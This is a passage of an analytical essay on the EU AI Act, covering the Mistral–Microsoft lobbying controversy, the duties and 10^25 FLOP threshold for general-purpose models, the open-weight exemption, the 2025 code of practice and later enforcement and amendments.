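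Calling the argument a lie, though, would require knowing what Mistral believed or planned in the autumn. The partnership came eighty days after the deal on the Act. Bertuzzi thought it unrealistic that the companies had finalised it "in less than a month", but he was presumably counting from early February, when the member states approved the final text. The companies could have begun talking after 8 December, but they could equally have been talking throughout the trilogue, and Euronews reported that it was unclear whether they had. Zenner, whose message had prompted the charge, told Euronews that "if this is the case", there might be grounds to look further into the lobbying and what the French government had said.

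Even overlapping talks would not show that Microsoft directed the campaign. Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules, and Microsoft could benefit without asking for anything. The drop in Big Tech's lobbying fits this explanation and a secret arrangement equally well, because a company can lobby less when somebody else is already making its case. Microsoft's October paper is some evidence against a secret arrangement, since Microsoft asked for rules on the most capable models while Mistral opposed all rules on models. But the paper could have been a fallback position in case the campaign failed.

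Microsoft's investment was also small. It was equal to less than 4 per cent of the $415 million Mistral had just raised from investors who included the American companies Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia and Salesforce, and to under 1 per cent of Mistral's value. Access to Azure's customers was probably worth more to Mistral than the money. Anyone who followed the company in December knew that this European champion depended partly on American capital.

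Neither Microsoft nor Mistral responded immediately to questions from Robertson (2024), in *A Mistral chills European regulators*. Fortune (2024) reported that when the Commission said it would examine the deal for competition problems, Microsoft declined to comment and Mistral did not respond. A French official said the government had not known about the deal in advance, according to The Star's *France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal, official says* (2024). Zenner suspected that the government had been as surprised as everyone else, but Bertuzzi thought Mistral had probably told it something.

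Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front for its lobbying, in breach of transparency rules. Answering that would have required the dates of the companies' first contacts and any messages about the Act, but neither the February reporting nor Corporate Europe Observatory's account included them. According to AI CERTs, Britain's competition authority decided in May 2024 that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation, but that decision concerned Microsoft's influence over Mistral's business, not the lobbying.

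Mistral has continued to oppose rules that some of its American rivals want. franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Mensch accused OpenAI and Anthropic of seeking regulation to stop competitors from catching up. This suggests that Mistral was also pursuing its own interests in 2023, although its conduct in 2026 is only weak evidence of its motives three years earlier.

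Mowshowitz ended by appealing to Parliament, which could still change the law now that it knew "who was behind all this and why". Two weeks later, on 13 March 2024, Parliament approved the negotiated text.

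## The compute threshold and the effects of the Act

The law that Parliament approved in March 2024 puts duties on every developer of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, the Act's term for a foundation model. Each developer must write technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

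A stricter tier covers models "with systemic risk". Their developers must also evaluate the models, partly by having people try to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce the risks the models could pose across the EU, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and secure the models against theft and tampering. Fines for breaking the rules on GPAI models can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Many accounts of the deal, such as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act* (2023), gave larger figures of 7 per cent and 35 million euros, which are the maximum for banned uses.

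Spain's October 2023 plan would have required more than the Act does, including outside testing and independent audits. Under the Act, developers can run the evaluations themselves and follow a code of practice to show that they comply.

### Where the threshold falls

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. For a language model, a simple formula gives the approximate total:

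training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words that the model learns from. Running the model on one token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

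Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twelfth of the threshold. To reach 10^25, Meta would have had to train the same model on 24 trillion tokens.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a threshold ten times higher, 10^26. Trevor Levin, who covered EU policy at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought that GPT-4 probably met the European threshold and that Google's Gemini might, and he knew of no other model that did. The research group Epoch AI has estimated GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. In *AI #42*, his roundup of 14 December, Mowshowitz reported an estimate of 9 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra, the largest Gemini model, which would put it at nine times the European threshold but just under the American one.

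"Again, what a coincidence," Mowshowitz wrote, apparently hinting that Google had kept the model small enough to avoid the American rules. This seems unlikely, since he noted that the estimate had wide error bars, and Google announced Gemini only five weeks after Biden signed the order. A training run of that size takes months, so Google would have had to choose the size before the threshold was public.

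The American threshold also triggered much lighter duties. Developers above it had to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests, but the order did not make them reduce the risks they found. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #41*, on 7 December, that Donald Trump had promised to cancel the order if he won the election. Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

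### The exemption for open-weight models

For some weeks after the deal, it was unclear how far the rules applied to open-weight models. Sabrina Küspert, who worked on AI policy at the Commission, wrote that there were "no exemptions". The Washington Post reported "broad exemptions" for open-source models, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, celebrated. Levin guessed that both could be true if open models were exempt from the ordinary duties but not from the stricter tier. One of his readers thought the whole value of the law depended on this question, because a law that exempted powerful open models would add paperwork and give only the appearance of safety.

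Levin's guess was right. The developer of an open-weight model below the threshold is exempt from writing the technical documentation and from supplying information to the companies that build on the model, but still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models above the threshold.

To qualify as open, a model needs a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and its developer must publish the parameters. Willison (2025) looked into a theory that Meta calls its Llama models "open source" to benefit from these rules. Meta's licence does not meet the standard definition of open source, but the Act does not require developers to use that definition.

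An open model soon reached the stricter tier. In July 2024, Meta published a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. The Act allows developers to publish such models but requires them to look for dangers and reduce them. This is most useful before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights. Mowshowitz's objection that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model still applies after release.

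### Mowshowitz puts off his verdict

Mowshowitz did not judge the deal in December 2023. *AI #41* came out while the last trilogue was under way, and its section on regulation dealt with American proposals. A week later, in *AI #42*, he said he had written and then removed a section on the agreement. It had covered press claims that the Act exempted open-source models, would restrict mathematics, would count taking an average in Excel as AI, and would cripple every small business. He complained that coverage had been "terrible at telling us what is in the bill" and wanted to wait until he knew, even if he had to read the whole law himself, which he begged his readers to spare him.

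His next roundup, *AI #43*, mentioned the Act only in passing. He reported a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said the United States needed testing requirements like the EU's for powerful models. He warned that such polls do not show that the public cares much about the subject. He also agreed with a writer in *Foreign Affairs* that the EU had weakened its position by exempting its militaries.

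Waiting was sensible because there was no final text to judge. Morrison Foerster said the negotiators had agreed only on principles for the last disputed points and left officials to draft the wording. Meyer (2023), in *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act*, noted that the hard details had yet to emerge. According to Axios' *EU isn't done with its AI Act yet* (2023), the final text was expected in early February.

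By late February 2024 the text was public, but Mowshowitz had still not finished reading it. The published English version was long, at 241,722 tokens by Willison's count. Mowshowitz planned to go on reading when he had time and "find out exactly how bad they made it". His first impression was that all the changes so far seemed to have made the Act worse, mostly without helping Mistral. He did not list the changes, and he wrote this in an angry passage where he also attacked Mistral over its partnership with Microsoft.

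Mowshowitz's impression that the Act had got worse is fair when it is compared with Spain's October plan, because the agreement dropped the outside testing and the audits. But it kept the stricter tier, enforced by fines, which was the part he had most wanted in November. The threshold should not have troubled him much either. He had said then that a law could reasonably require little or nothing of models at GPT-4's level, and 10^25 FLOP is below the estimate for GPT-4.

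He was also largely right that the changes did little for Mistral. Mixtral, the company's best open model in December 2023, uses about 13 billion parameters for each token. Mistral would have had to train it on nearly 130 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, so the stricter tier would not have affected it. The exemption for open models spared Mistral some paperwork on Mixtral, but it did not cover Mistral Large, because the company kept that model's weights private.

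### Levin's hopes and Hacker's doubts

Levin, who shares Mowshowitz's concern about catastrophic risks, was more encouraged by the deal. He pointed out that the EU accounts for about 17 per cent of the world economy, so developers would probably comply with its rules if they were sensible and not too expensive. Rules on training would also have effects outside Europe, since a company is unlikely to pay to train a separate model for Europeans, though it can easily offer them a different version of a chatbot. He also thought it was a good sign that the EU had passed fairly strong rules after the industry and its allies in government had fought them.

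The EU could not pause AI development alone, and the Act left many details to the AI Office and to the bodies that write technical standards. Levin thought the result might be a strong incentive to develop AI safely, but that the rules might also turn out too vague, industry might capture the process, or the burden might drive developers out of Europe.

The legal scholar Philipp Hacker thought the rules should go further. Writing in Verfassungsblog (2023) five days after the deal, he argued that smaller developers could also afford basic safety measures. He cited a study that expected compliance to cost roughly 1 per cent of total development costs for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. He placed the ChatGPT and Bard of the time in this class, below GPT-4 and Gemini. He thought every developer, including Mistral and Aleph Alpha, could and should pay this much, and he worried about the safety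 of releasing Mixtral openly.

Hacker's figure is a good answer to the claim that safety rules would ruin European developers, at least for models of that size, but it may not hold for smaller ones. If compliance cost the same for a model that was ten times cheaper to develop, it would take up 10 per cent of the budget instead of 1 per cent. A threshold spares small developers this problem, but it also means that the developer of a model trained with a tenth of the threshold's compute has no duty to test it for dangers, however widely people use it, unless the Commission intervenes. Whether that is acceptable depends on what such a model can do, which in 2023 was much less than GPT-4 could.

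### From text to enforcement

The Act entered into force in August 2024, as Kaminski and Selbst note, but its rules apply in stages. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for GPAI models from 2 August 2025, less than 20 months after the deal, although Mowshowitz had written in *AI #42* that "nothing is going into effect for several years". Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of GPAI models only on 2 August 2026.

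The code of practice, published in July 2025, calls for developers of models in the stricter tier to write down how they will assess and manage severe risks, and to always examine four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. Loss of control is the danger Mowshowitz fears most, and the joint paper of November 2023 contained nothing comparable.

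OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, and so did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies whose objections had nearly kept foundation models out of the law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, but Meta still has to meet the duties in the Act and show the Commission by other means that it does.

Signatures are weak evidence that the Act has made anyone safer. Several of these companies tested their models for dangerous abilities and had published safety policies before the code existed. The code lets a regulator check some of what they did voluntarily, which would matter most if a company later wanted to stop doing it.

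The rules on uses have fared worse. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quoted Gabriele Mazzini, the main author of the Commission's original draft, who said in September 2025 that "under the influence of alarmism and time pressure solid laws are not created". Two months later the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Omnibus moved the duties for most high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. It left the duties for GPAI models in place.

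Germany wanted more than a delay. In April 2026, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he would push to "exempt industrial AI" from the EU's rules. Ten member states, including Spain and the Netherlands, opposed him, which the newsletter judged was enough to block the plan. In November 2023 the German government had insisted that the law should regulate applications rather than models. By the time Merz sought to exempt a large class of applications, the duties on models were already in force.

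Mowshowitz considered a law that covered uses but exempted models the worst possible outcome. Until the end of 2027, the EU will have almost the opposite, with rules for models but few for uses apart from the bans and some requirements to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

### Has Mistral crossed the threshold?

Mistral has probably trained at least one model in the stricter tier. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters, so its training passed 10^25 FLOP if Mistral used more than about 13.6 trillion tokens. Mistral did not publish its token count, but Meta used more than 13.6 trillion for the Llama 3.1 models it released the same week.

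The case is less clear for Mistral Large 3, which came out in December 2025. Panter (2025), in *Working Notes*, reported that Mistral had trained it on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get around 40 per cent of that. At this rate the chips would need about 97 days to reach the threshold. The model uses 41 billion parameters for each token, so Mistral would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, which is a lot even for 2025. The model could therefore be above or below the threshold.

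If Mistral is in the stricter tier, the rules have not stopped it from releasing large open models. Panter thought they might even give it an advantage, because many European companies are reluctant to use Chinese models and Mistral can offer them an open one from a developer that has signed the code and prepared most of the legal paperwork. This is one observer's impression, but it suggests a way the Act could help Mistral that Mowshowitz did not consider in February 2024.

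### Compute and capability

A fixed threshold is useful only as long as compute is a good guide to what a model can do. It becomes a worse guide as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed halved each year, matching a model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2022 would take about 1.3 × 10^24 in 2026, far below the threshold. This matters little if the model is only as capable as GPT-4, but the same trend would eventually bring more dangerous models under the threshold too.

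When a developer does not publish its training compute, outsiders have to estimate it, as they did for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and can easily get it wrong. The Act deals with this by requiring developers to notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold.

Compute still has advantages for a regulator. A developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists. The Act also only presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and the developer can argue, with evidence, that it doesn't. The Commission can put a model that falls below the threshold in the stricter tier because of its abilities or its reach, for example if it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.
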